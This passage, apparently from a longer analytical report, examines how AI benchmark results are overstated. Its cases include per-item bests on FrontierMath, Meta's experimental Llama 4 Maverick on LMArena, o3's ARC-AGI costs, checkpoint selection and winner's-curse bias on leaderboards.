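That allowance for errors was much too small. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. An unsolved problem in the 2025 study may therefore have had a faulty question or answer key, and the estimate that 20% were out of reach no longer holds.

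Tier 4 is a better test of the forecast because Epoch AI kept a count of the problems solved by at least one model while single-run scores rose.

| Model tested | Its score on one run | Solved by any model so far |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra, on the corrected problems | 98% | 100% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and dates from when models had collectively solved nine of the 48 private problems. The second comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% is 18 problems, at least nine of which were not among those solved earlier. The per-item best was a correct sign that single-run scores would rise, but it was far too low as an estimate of how high.

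The results on Tiers 1 to 3 fit the forecast better. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in one run, compared with 29% in the 2025 study, but below the 57% that the older models had reached together. Without results for each problem, the rise could come from more reliably solving problems that older models sometimes solved, from solving new ones, or from both. The 2025 study proposed comparing results problem by problem whenever a new model does well.

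Across ten runs at its highest reasoning effort, the standard GPT-5.4 model solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once. GPT-5.4 Pro solved the same share in a single run.

In September 2026, Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains that AI had solved every problem only if attempts by different models at different times were counted together. GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem, but its own score was 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Combining attempts now makes little practical difference on Tier 4 because the best single score is so close to the maximum.

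Taking the best result for each item also gives full credit to solutions that may not show the intended skill. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. According to 量子位, when Tier 4 was new, models had solved only three problems, relying on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified.

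FrontierMath at least has a fixed list of problems, so the failures are visible. Announcements that AI has solved an open problem often leave out how many problems the developers tried and how many attempts they made. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such results "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark gives every model the same 68 open problems and a $300 budget for each. Of the first five models they tested, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero.

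### Similar totals from different items

Counting an item as solved if any run solved it gives a higher score than each individual run only if the runs solve different items. The two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 each solved six problems, with four in common, for a combined total of eight. One run used the ChatGPT web app and the other used Epoch AI's scaffold. With only one run of each, it is unclear whether they solved different problems because of the setup or by chance.

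Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, separated the two by repeating every setup unchanged. She studied the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model decides which of two others gave the better answer. She kept 500 prompts and both models' answers fixed, and had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini under eight sets of instructions. She ran the default instructions three times and the others twice, for a total of 17 runs.

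The average scores for the eight setups ranged only from 49.4 to 53.9, on a scale where 50 means the two models are even. Yet 73.6% of the prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss in at least one run.

| Change from the default setup | Change in overall score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | About 1 point | 21.2% | – |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | −0.5 points | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
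| Verdict only, without reasoning | −4.1 points | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The last column subtracts the average rate at which the two setups disagree with their own reruns. For the accuracy-first criteria, rerunning an unchanged setup would produce about three quarters as many changed outcomes. The verdict-only setup had a larger effect beyond this rerun variation, mostly because the judge called many more ties. That setup also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole effect.

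Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Most of the instability was in close contests. When the judge had scored the two answers equally, a rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time, compared with about 5% when its preference was clearest.

The 73.6% is a count over many runs and would probably grow with more of them, so the fair comparison for a single change of instructions is the 21.2%. The 73.6% does show how counting each model's best result on each prompt would affect this benchmark. On every prompt that changed, each model, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, won or tied in at least one run. Together with the six prompts that were tied in every run, these make up 371 of the 496 prompts with complete results. If a model got credit for every prompt on which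 it won or tied in at least one run, both models would score at least 74.8%.

Scaffolds can also change which items a model solves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and estimated how much of the variation came from the model, the scaffold, the task and their combinations. It put the probability at 84% that, on individual tasks, the choice of scaffold produced more variation than the choice of model. A scaffold that helps on some tasks and hurts on others can leave the total score unchanged while increasing the number of items solved by at least one attempt.

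Hardy and colleagues also measured whether two scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order on the same tasks. Their inter-scaffold reliability is the share of the variation in scores that both scaffolds would reproduce:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{model differences shared by both scaffolds}}{\text{shared differences} + \text{differences that depend on the scaffold}}$$

A value of 1 means the scaffold never affects the ranking. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. These figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The measure describes only rankings, so it does not show how large a per-item best would be.

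On Online-Mind2Web, adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the estimated reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because results on every new task would depend on the scaffold in the same way. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.935 or higher on all nine benchmarks.

### A human panel as the standard

The human scores published beside AI results can have the same problem. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says that "Humans can solve 100%" of it. That figure describes a panel's combined results. ARC Prize tested 400 people on 1,417 candidate tasks, with about nine or ten people trying each. It kept a task if at least two of them solved it within two attempts and excluded the rest.

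The rule is a little stricter than a per-item best, which would need only one success. But the 100% follows from the selection, since any task that would have lowered it was left out. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average human score as 60%. AI systems also get two attempts at each task (ARC Prize, 2025), but the 100% combines results from several people, so a single model's score should be compared with the 60%.

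The panel rule can admit tasks that most people fail. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a task, there is an 85% chance that at least two of ten will solve it. Even a task with a 10% chance per person would qualify about one time in four. The 100% figure still shows that people can solve every task, and ARC Prize needed to establish this before using the puzzles to look for gaps in AI ability.

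ARC Prize used a similar rule for ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that each game was beaten by at least two people. All 10 people who tried one game solved it and only 6 of 12 solved another, but both games count equally towards the 100%.

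## Result tables that combine different versions of a model

Developers usually report a new model's results as a row of scores, one for each benchmark. Readers assume that the same version of the model produced every score. If the developer picked a different version for each benchmark, there may be no single version that achieves all the scores in the row.

The ten-task test shows how this works if the first five tasks form one benchmark and the last five form another.

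| | Tasks 1–5 | Tasks 6–10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Per-benchmark best | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rerunning A on the first benchmark and B on the second will reproduce both 100% scores. Checking each score separately therefore won't reveal the problem, which is that the table lists both in one row under one name.

Write $s_{c,b}$ for configuration $c$'s score on benchmark $b$, and suppose there are $B$ benchmarks of equal size. The average of the per-benchmark bests lies between the score of the best single configuration and the per-item best:

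$$\max_c \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} s_{c,b} \;\le\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} \max_c s_{c,b} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_c x_{c,i}$$

From left to right, the first quantity uses one configuration throughout, the second may use a different one for each benchmark, and the third may use a different one for each item. The gap between the first two is the average number of points by which the best single configuration falls below the top score on each benchmark. A is 0 points below the top score on the first benchmark and 80 points below the top score on the second, so the gap is 40 points.

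The size of the gap depends on how the tasks are grouped. If the odd-numbered tasks formed one benchmark and the even-numbered tasks the other, A and B would each score 60% on both, so taking the best score on each benchmark would also give 60%. Taking the best scores inflates results most when each version is good at a different benchmark, which is likely if the developer tuned a version for each one.

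### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In one sentence of its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta claimed that Maverick had the best performance-to-cost ratio in its class and cited an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its ratings work like those in chess, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons.

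Meta reported the 1417 under the name of the model it released, but an unreleased version had earned that score. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many users assumed that it was the public one, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop in rank may overstate the difference in quality, since many models on the list had nearly the same score.

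The two versions behaved differently. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, which show long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. When the site adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, compared its answers with the released model's and wrote, "They aren't close" (quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*).

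The experimental version had a higher Arena score but was not necessarily the better model. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), an analysis published soon after the launch, calls the experimental version's character "juvenile" and describes the released model as "quite smart" with a reasonable tone. It also notes that tuning for the Arena had made other open models worse at maths and coding. It is unclear whether the same happened to the experimental Maverick. If it did, the two versions would resemble A and B, each ahead on a different benchmark.

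Meta had disclosed part of this. It called the model an "experimental chat version" in the post, labelled it as optimised for conversation, and submitted it under a name ending in "Experimental". heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. LMArena still said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it promised to update its rules. The policy LMArena published in May 2025 limits the public leaderboard to generally available models. Developers can still test unreleased variants privately, as Meta did with 27 before the Llama 4 launch.

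Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the mixed results to the services hosting the released model, which he said needed several days to get their setups working properly. He denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Hosting faults could explain why the released model did better on one service than on another, but not why it differed from the Arena version, which was a different model.

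An outside tester's score can also be lower than the developer's for ordinary reasons, such as how answers are graded. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, at first rejected multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, Llama 4 Maverick's overall score rose from 49 to 50, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout's rose from 36 to 43. A low score from an outside tester is therefore weak evidence that the developer used a different version.

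In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, made a stronger allegation. He told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Meta's developers had used "different models for different benchmarks" to get higher scores, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Taken literally, this describes a table that reports the best score on each benchmark, whichever model achieved it. But LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. The published quotations do not identify the benchmarks.

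Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta "later admitted" using specialised, unreleased versions tuned for specific tasks, but does not say when or where Meta admitted this. The launch post mentions only one such version and one benchmark.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An unreleased version earned the 1417 | Meta's launch post |
| Meta had customised that version to appeal to human voters | LMArena's statement |
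| The released version ranked 32nd | LMArena's leaderboard, as reported by The Decoder |
| Other benchmarks also had their own versions | LeCun's account; Kahn's report, which gives no source |

Independent testing gives some evidence on the last claim. Meta published a separate table of scores for the released weights, which *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of the public documents, reproduces. The table includes a score of 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the released model at 67%. Differences in prompts, settings or luck could easily explain the three-point gap, so there is no reason to think that Meta used a special version for that score. This one result doesn't show whether Meta did so for other scores in the table, and it doesn't contradict LeCun if he meant other benchmarks.

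### Choosing a checkpoint for each benchmark

Researchers can produce the same kind of table from a single training run, because a model's scores on different benchmarks often peak at different steps. If a researcher tests the model every 20 steps and reports the highest score on each benchmark, the numbers in one row may come from several checkpoints. These checkpoints share a name and most of their training, so the mixture is easy to overlook.

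*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (September 2026) measured how much this can add. The study is about reinforcement learning for maths and coding. During training, the model writes a solution, then the software goes back to some point in it and generates alternative continuations. The study compares four ways of choosing that point, two new and two baselines, across three models and two subjects, for a total of 24 training runs, or arms. Each arm has three benchmark scores and an average. The maths benchmarks are OlympiadBench, AIME 2026 and a 500-problem sample of Omni-MATH. The coding benchmarks are the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench.

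The main results use the checkpoint with the best average for each arm, so all three benchmark scores in a row come from the same model. An appendix recomputes every arm under two other rules. The first picks the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, which the paper describes as "three different models per row". The second compares all arms in a group at the same fixed training budget.

| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Average gain over the fixed budget |
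|---|---|
| Same training budget for every arm | – |
| One checkpoint per arm, chosen for its average | About 1.3 points |
| A separate checkpoint for each benchmark | About 1.8 points |

The paper gives the figure in the bottom row separately for the baselines (1.98 points) and the new methods (1.71). Each group has 12 arms, so the overall average is about 1.8. The paper also reports that separate checkpoints add 0.52 points over one shared checkpoint, which leaves about 1.3 points for the middle row. Most of the gain therefore came from using the scores to choose when to stop, and much less came from choosing a different stopping point for each benchmark.

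By the formula above, the 0.52 is the average gap between the shared checkpoint's score on a benchmark and the best score any checkpoint reached on it. The gap is small because the checkpoints were closely related and the benchmarks in each group tested similar skills, so a checkpoint that scored near the best on one maths benchmark usually did so on the others. Some of the gap is probably due to chance, since AIME 2026 has only 30 problems.

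A gain of half a point is too small to make a weak method look strong, and the study's main conclusion for maths still held. One of the new methods had the best average on all three models under every rule. Choosing peak checkpoints did not create that lead, because it helped the baselines slightly more.

Rankings did change where scores were closer. In maths on OLMo-3-7B, PROBE-JS beat LENS-SHIFT, the other new method, by 23.3 to 22.2 when each used its best shared checkpoint, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed budget. In coding on Qwen3-4B, PROBE-JS led with 32.2 under the shared-checkpoint rule, but a baseline led at the fixed budget. Papers often claim improvements of about this size, and according to the study, most papers on this kind of training do not state how they chose their checkpoints.

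The 0.52 is also an average over one set of experiments, so it is not an upper limit. Versions tuned for different purposes can be much further apart than two checkpoints from one run. The study's main table has an example of a larger separation. Its rows place maths and coding scores side by side, but the researchers trained a separate model for each subject. In the PROBE-JS row for OLMo-3-7B, the maths score of 23.3 comes from step 260 of one run, and the coding score of 34.9 comes from step 520 of another. The table gives the step numbers and names the training data for coding, so a careful reader can tell that the scores come from different models. Someone who copied only the scores into a summary would be reporting them as if one model had achieved both.

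Even a score from a single checkpoint may come from a model that no longer exists. The researchers saved no checkpoints from the maths runs on OLMo and Nemotron, and took the results from logs of tests run during training. The 23.3 was a real result for one configuration, but nobody can load that configuration.

*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) compares several training methods on five benchmarks and lists the checkpoint behind each row. Most of the trained methods use step 200. For SFT and OPSD, the researchers chose the checkpoint by comparing scores on the same five benchmarks. They picked step 25 for SFT, and step 60 on the smaller model and step 100 on the larger one for OPSD. Each row still describes one model, but only the SFT and OPSD checkpoints were selected by benchmark score. Judging by the gain of about 1.3 points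 in the study of 24 arms, this selection could matter in a close comparison.

*AIPO* (2026) avoids both problems. The researchers set aside some of the training questions, tested every reinforcement-learning method on them every ten steps, and kept each method's best-scoring checkpoint. They then tested that checkpoint on all the benchmarks. They used the same selection rule for every method and did not use benchmark scores to choose.

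### Accuracy from one setting and cost from another

Many tables list price or speed beside accuracy. A model can often score higher if it generates more text or makes more attempts, but this costs more and takes longer. If a table takes accuracy from the expensive setting and price from the cheap one, it reports a combination that neither setting achieves. The listed price can be far too low for the listed accuracy, because a small gain in accuracy sometimes requires a large increase in computing.

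OpenAI's o3 is a well-documented example of how far apart the settings can be. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) gives results for two settings on the same 100 tasks.

| Samples per task | Score | Estimated cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
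| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The second setting scored 12 points higher and cost about 170 times as much. A row that paired its 87.5% score with the first setting's cost of $26 a task would understate the cost by more than $4,500 a task, even though both figures are true. For comparison, ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a task. It published both settings in full but put only the cheaper one on its public leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000.

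The costs are estimates. ARC Prize has revised them as OpenAI published new prices, and now bases them on the price of a later product, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens. The ratio between the two settings' costs is more reliable than either dollar figure because it is the same at any price per token.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model to the public as o3 and confirmed that it was not the o3 preview that ARC Prize had tested. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, compared with 76% and 88% for the preview's two settings. The 53% counts seven tasks as wrong because the model returned no answer to them. Leaving those tasks out would raise the medium score only to about 57%.

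According to ARC Prize, the released o3 differed from the preview in five ways. It was a different model, could process images, had less computing power for each answer, and had extra tuning for chat and other products. OpenAI also did not train it directly on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, whereas the preview's training had included 75% of the public training set. The test results show that a buyer of o3 should not have expected the preview's score at any price OpenAI offered, but how much of the drop came from each difference cannot be determined from them.

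ARC Prize's results table for the release lists o3 at medium effort with scores of 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and a cost of $2.52 per task. The column heading indicates that this cost applies only to ARC-AGI-2. A reader who missed the heading could easily combine the cost with the ARC-AGI-1 score and wrongly report that o3 solved 53% of the puzzles for $2.52 each.

At high reasoning effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. The tasks it answered were probably easier than average, since the tasks it didn't answer were also harder for models at lower effort. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%, below the 41% at low effort. ARC Prize left the high-effort result off its leaderboard and warned against reporting it.

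The same release produced a similar gap on FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models solved about 2%. Epoch AI tested the public version in April 2025 and got about 10%. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI's published results also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public version for speed and everyday use.

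This case is harder to interpret than the one on ARC-AGI-1 because, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out, the set of FrontierMath problems also changed between the two tests. The model, the amount of computing and the problems all differed, so the 15-point gap does not measure the effect of any one of them. Still, a comparison table that placed the 25% score beside the public version's price or response time would have implied that customers could get both together, which OpenAI had not shown.

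## Reporting the best of many noisy measurements

The scores in a table can be too high even when one configuration produced them all. If a developer tests several configurations and reports only the highest-scoring one, it will usually score lower on a new test. Statisticians call this overstatement selection bias, or the winner's curse. The second name comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

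### Why the highest score is too high

A configuration's measured score is its true accuracy (its average score over many repetitions of the test) plus an error due to chance. If an evaluator chooses a configuration before testing, this error is zero on average. The error in the highest of several scores is positive on average, because a lucky error makes a score more likely to be the highest.

Suppose ten identical configurations each have a 50% chance of solving any item, and each makes an independent attempt at the same 200 items. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is

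$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

If ten configurations each have a true accuracy of 50% and are scored on 200 items, the highest score is expected to be about 55.4%, or 1.54 standard errors above the true value. With a pass mark of 55%, a configuration chosen in advance would pass about 9% of the time, while the best of the ten would pass about 61% of the time. If the evaluator retested that best configuration on 200 new items, its chance of passing would fall back to about 9%.

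The bias does not depend on the configurations being identical. Write $s_c$ for configuration $c$'s true accuracy, $\hat{s}_c$ for its measured score, and $\hat{c}$ for the configuration with the highest measured score. Then, on average over repeated tests,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{s}_{\hat{c}}] \;\ge\; \max_c s_c \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[s_{\hat{c}}]$$

The first inequality holds because the highest measured score is never below the measured score of the truly best configuration. The second holds because the chosen configuration cannot be better than the best one. Selection bias is the difference between the two outer terms.

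For $k$ configurations with the same true accuracy and normally distributed errors, the bias is at most the standard error times $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. This formula is a good guide to how the bias grows, but it is too high when $k$ is small. With a standard error of 3.5 points:

| Configurations tested | Expected bias of the highest score | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 4.2 points |
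| 5 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 10.7 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few configurations, and going from 10 to 100 adds only 3.4 points. A larger test reduces the bias because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. With 800 items instead of 200, every figure in the table would halve.

The bias is also smaller when one configuration is clearly better. If two configurations have true accuracies of 50% and 60%, the better one nearly always scores higher, and its reported score is about 0.3 points too high on average, compared with 2.0 points when the two are equally accurate.

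The bias is also smaller when the configurations are similar, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the bias for equally good configurations is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected highest measured score among the ten is 52.7% instead of 55.4%.

### The top of a leaderboard

A public leaderboard selects the highest of many scores by design. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this inflates the leading score on 14 benchmarks. They treated each benchmark's tasks as a random sample of the tasks it could have contained.

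Their method simulates selecting the top scorer. For SWE-bench Verified, the software draws 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranks all 173 submissions on that draw. It then records how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds the same submission's score on all 500 tasks. After 5,000 draws, it averages these differences and scales the result down, because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.

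| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Corrected | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The last column counts the models whose plausible ranks overlap with the leader's. The correction ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 on the LiveBench test. The telecom test has far fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its correction is smaller, probably because its leader is well ahead.

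A bias of 0.9 points matters on SWE-bench Verified because new records are often set by smaller margins. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. But the estimate is for the February 2026 leaderboard, so the bias may have been different when each record was set.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winning score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. These errors are larger than those for the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

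The correction accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, not for chance variation between runs. It cannot account for variants that a developer tested privately and never submitted.

### Private tests on LMArena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined private testing on LMArena, then also known as Chatbot Arena. The data covered 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The study found that developers could test several unreleased variants anonymously and publish only their preferred variant's score.

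Singh and colleagues found 27 variants from Meta before the Llama 4 launch, the most they found from any developer between January and March 2025, followed by Google with 10. Including the separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta had 43. The researchers did not have these variants' scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

They estimated the possible gain by simulating votes for a family of variants whose true ratings varied around 1200, calculating each variant's rating and keeping the highest. The revised preprint of 12 May 2025 gives two inconsistent results. Its main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while the summary at the start of the section reports about 100 points from 10. The figure of 50 is safer to use because it appears with the description of the simulation. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier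 version.

They also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard, using models from Cohere, where several of them work. Cohere competes with the other developers on LMArena. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of one model and two different variants of another. The figures after each score give the uncertainty above and below it.

| Submitted models | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked between them |
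|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Different variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical copies must be due to chance, and a gap that size is not unusual. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. A developer who always reported the higher of two such scores would overstate the model's performance by about 6 points on average.

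The 38-point gap between the two variants is about 2.2 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Part of the gap is probably a real difference in how much voters liked them, but one score for each variant is not enough to determine how much is real and how much is luck.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping intervals and are therefore consistent with noise. Singh and colleagues would agree, since noise allows a developer to gain by submitting the same model twice. The two sides disagree about how large the gain is and how long it lasts.

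LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants raises the best score by about 11 points when each has 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for equally good variants gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high. Ties make ratings less noisy and would lower the 14-point estimate.

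The simulated gain of 50 points is larger than LMArena's 11 mainly because the simulated variants differ in quality. The 11 points comes only from luck, while the 50 also includes the benefit of finding a better variant. LMArena considers that benefit legitimate, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Users get the improvement if the developer releases the variant it tested. But a rival that can submit only one variant may rank lower even if its models are better on average, as Singh and colleagues show in a second simulation.

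It is also unclear whether a variant that does better on LMArena is better elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more LMArena data, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard is scored by an AI judge rather than human voters, so the result does not show what would happen on the real leaderboard.

LMArena also argues, correctly, that the bias from luck disappears as new votes arrive, but this takes time if the earlier votes still count. An 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would fall to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000.

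The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed practice that benefited a few large companies, and they found no private variants from academic laboratories. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still describes the practice as undisclosed and the resulting scores as biased.

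Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish the score of every variant permanently and set a strict limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. LMArena's policy, last updated on 27 May 2025, does neither. LMArena shares the variants' scores privately with the developer. If a developer tests more than ten in parallel, LMArena labels the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

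A developer who tests exactly ten variants avoids the label but can still get most of the possible gain from luck. Scaling LMArena's own estimate from 50 variants to 10 gives a bias of about 7.5 points.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Leaderboard readers usually don't know how many variants a developer with a narrow lead tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants it would take for the lead to no longer be statistical evidence that the developer has a better model.

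The size of the bias depends on how closely the variants' errors are correlated. In the scenarios Yang and Chen examined, 27 related variants required the same margin of victory as 5 to 19 independent ones, so treating Meta's 27 variants as independent would probably overstate the bias.

This correlation is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions), which counted equally towards the overall score. When they pooled all the questions, the variants' results had a typical correlation of 0.90. The correlation between the overall scores was only 0.46, because most of the chance error came from the smaller benchmark, on which the variants agreed less. By the formula above, using 0.90 instead of 0.46 would understate the bias by more than half.

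Even the correlation of 0.46 depends on treating each question as a separate random draw. When Yang and Chen instead treated each MMLU subject as one draw, so that all its questions were included or left out together, the correlation rose to 0.92.

They then examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which a model ranked just above one from a different developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as statistical evidence even if the developer had tested only one variant, so hidden testing could change the conclusion in only three cases. Assuming a correlation of at least 0.56, the first-placed model's lead would still count as evidence if its developer had tested 17 hidden variants, but not if it had tested 27. The third-placed model's lead would not count if its developer had tested even three. Yang and Chen have no evidence that these developers tested hidden variants.

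### Choosing the best checkpoint

Researchers can introduce the same bias without a leaderboard by saving many checkpoints during training and reporting the best one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*BiGym 2.0*, 2026) measured the effect in a benchmark where a simulated humanoid robot does household tasks such as moving plates and loading a dishwasher. They trained each of the four methods in the table below three times on each task and tested about 20 checkpoints per run, with 100 attempts per checkpoint.

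Their main results use the average of each run's last five checkpoints, a rule they fixed in advance. The table compares this average with the score of each run's best checkpoint, averaged over nine tasks. The last column excludes the task of closing the dishwasher.

| Training method | Last five checkpoints | Best checkpoint | Gap in points | Gap on the other eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 67.9% | 74.0% | 6.1 | 6.0 |
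| Diffusion Policy | 55.7% | 61.1% | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| CQN-AS | 50.3% | 59.0% | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| DEAS | 40.8% | 54.4% | 13.6 | 6.6 |

Luck could produce gaps of 5 to 7 points. If 20 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50% and independent errors, and each were tested on 100 attempts, the best score would be about 59% on average. DEAS has a much larger gap because of a real decline on one task. Its runs reached an average of 97.0% at closing the dishwasher but averaged 27.2% over the last five checkpoints. Saving the earlier checkpoint would give a far better robot for that task, so the average of the last five understates what the training produced.

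Choosing the best checkpoint can also change which method appears better. On the task of moving a single plate, ACT leads Diffusion Policy by 70.0% to 67.3% on best checkpoints but trails it by 60.1% to 61.7% on the last five. The second difference is well within the variation between runs, so neither comparison establishes a winner. The four methods in the table rank in the same order whether they are scored on the best checkpoint or the last five.

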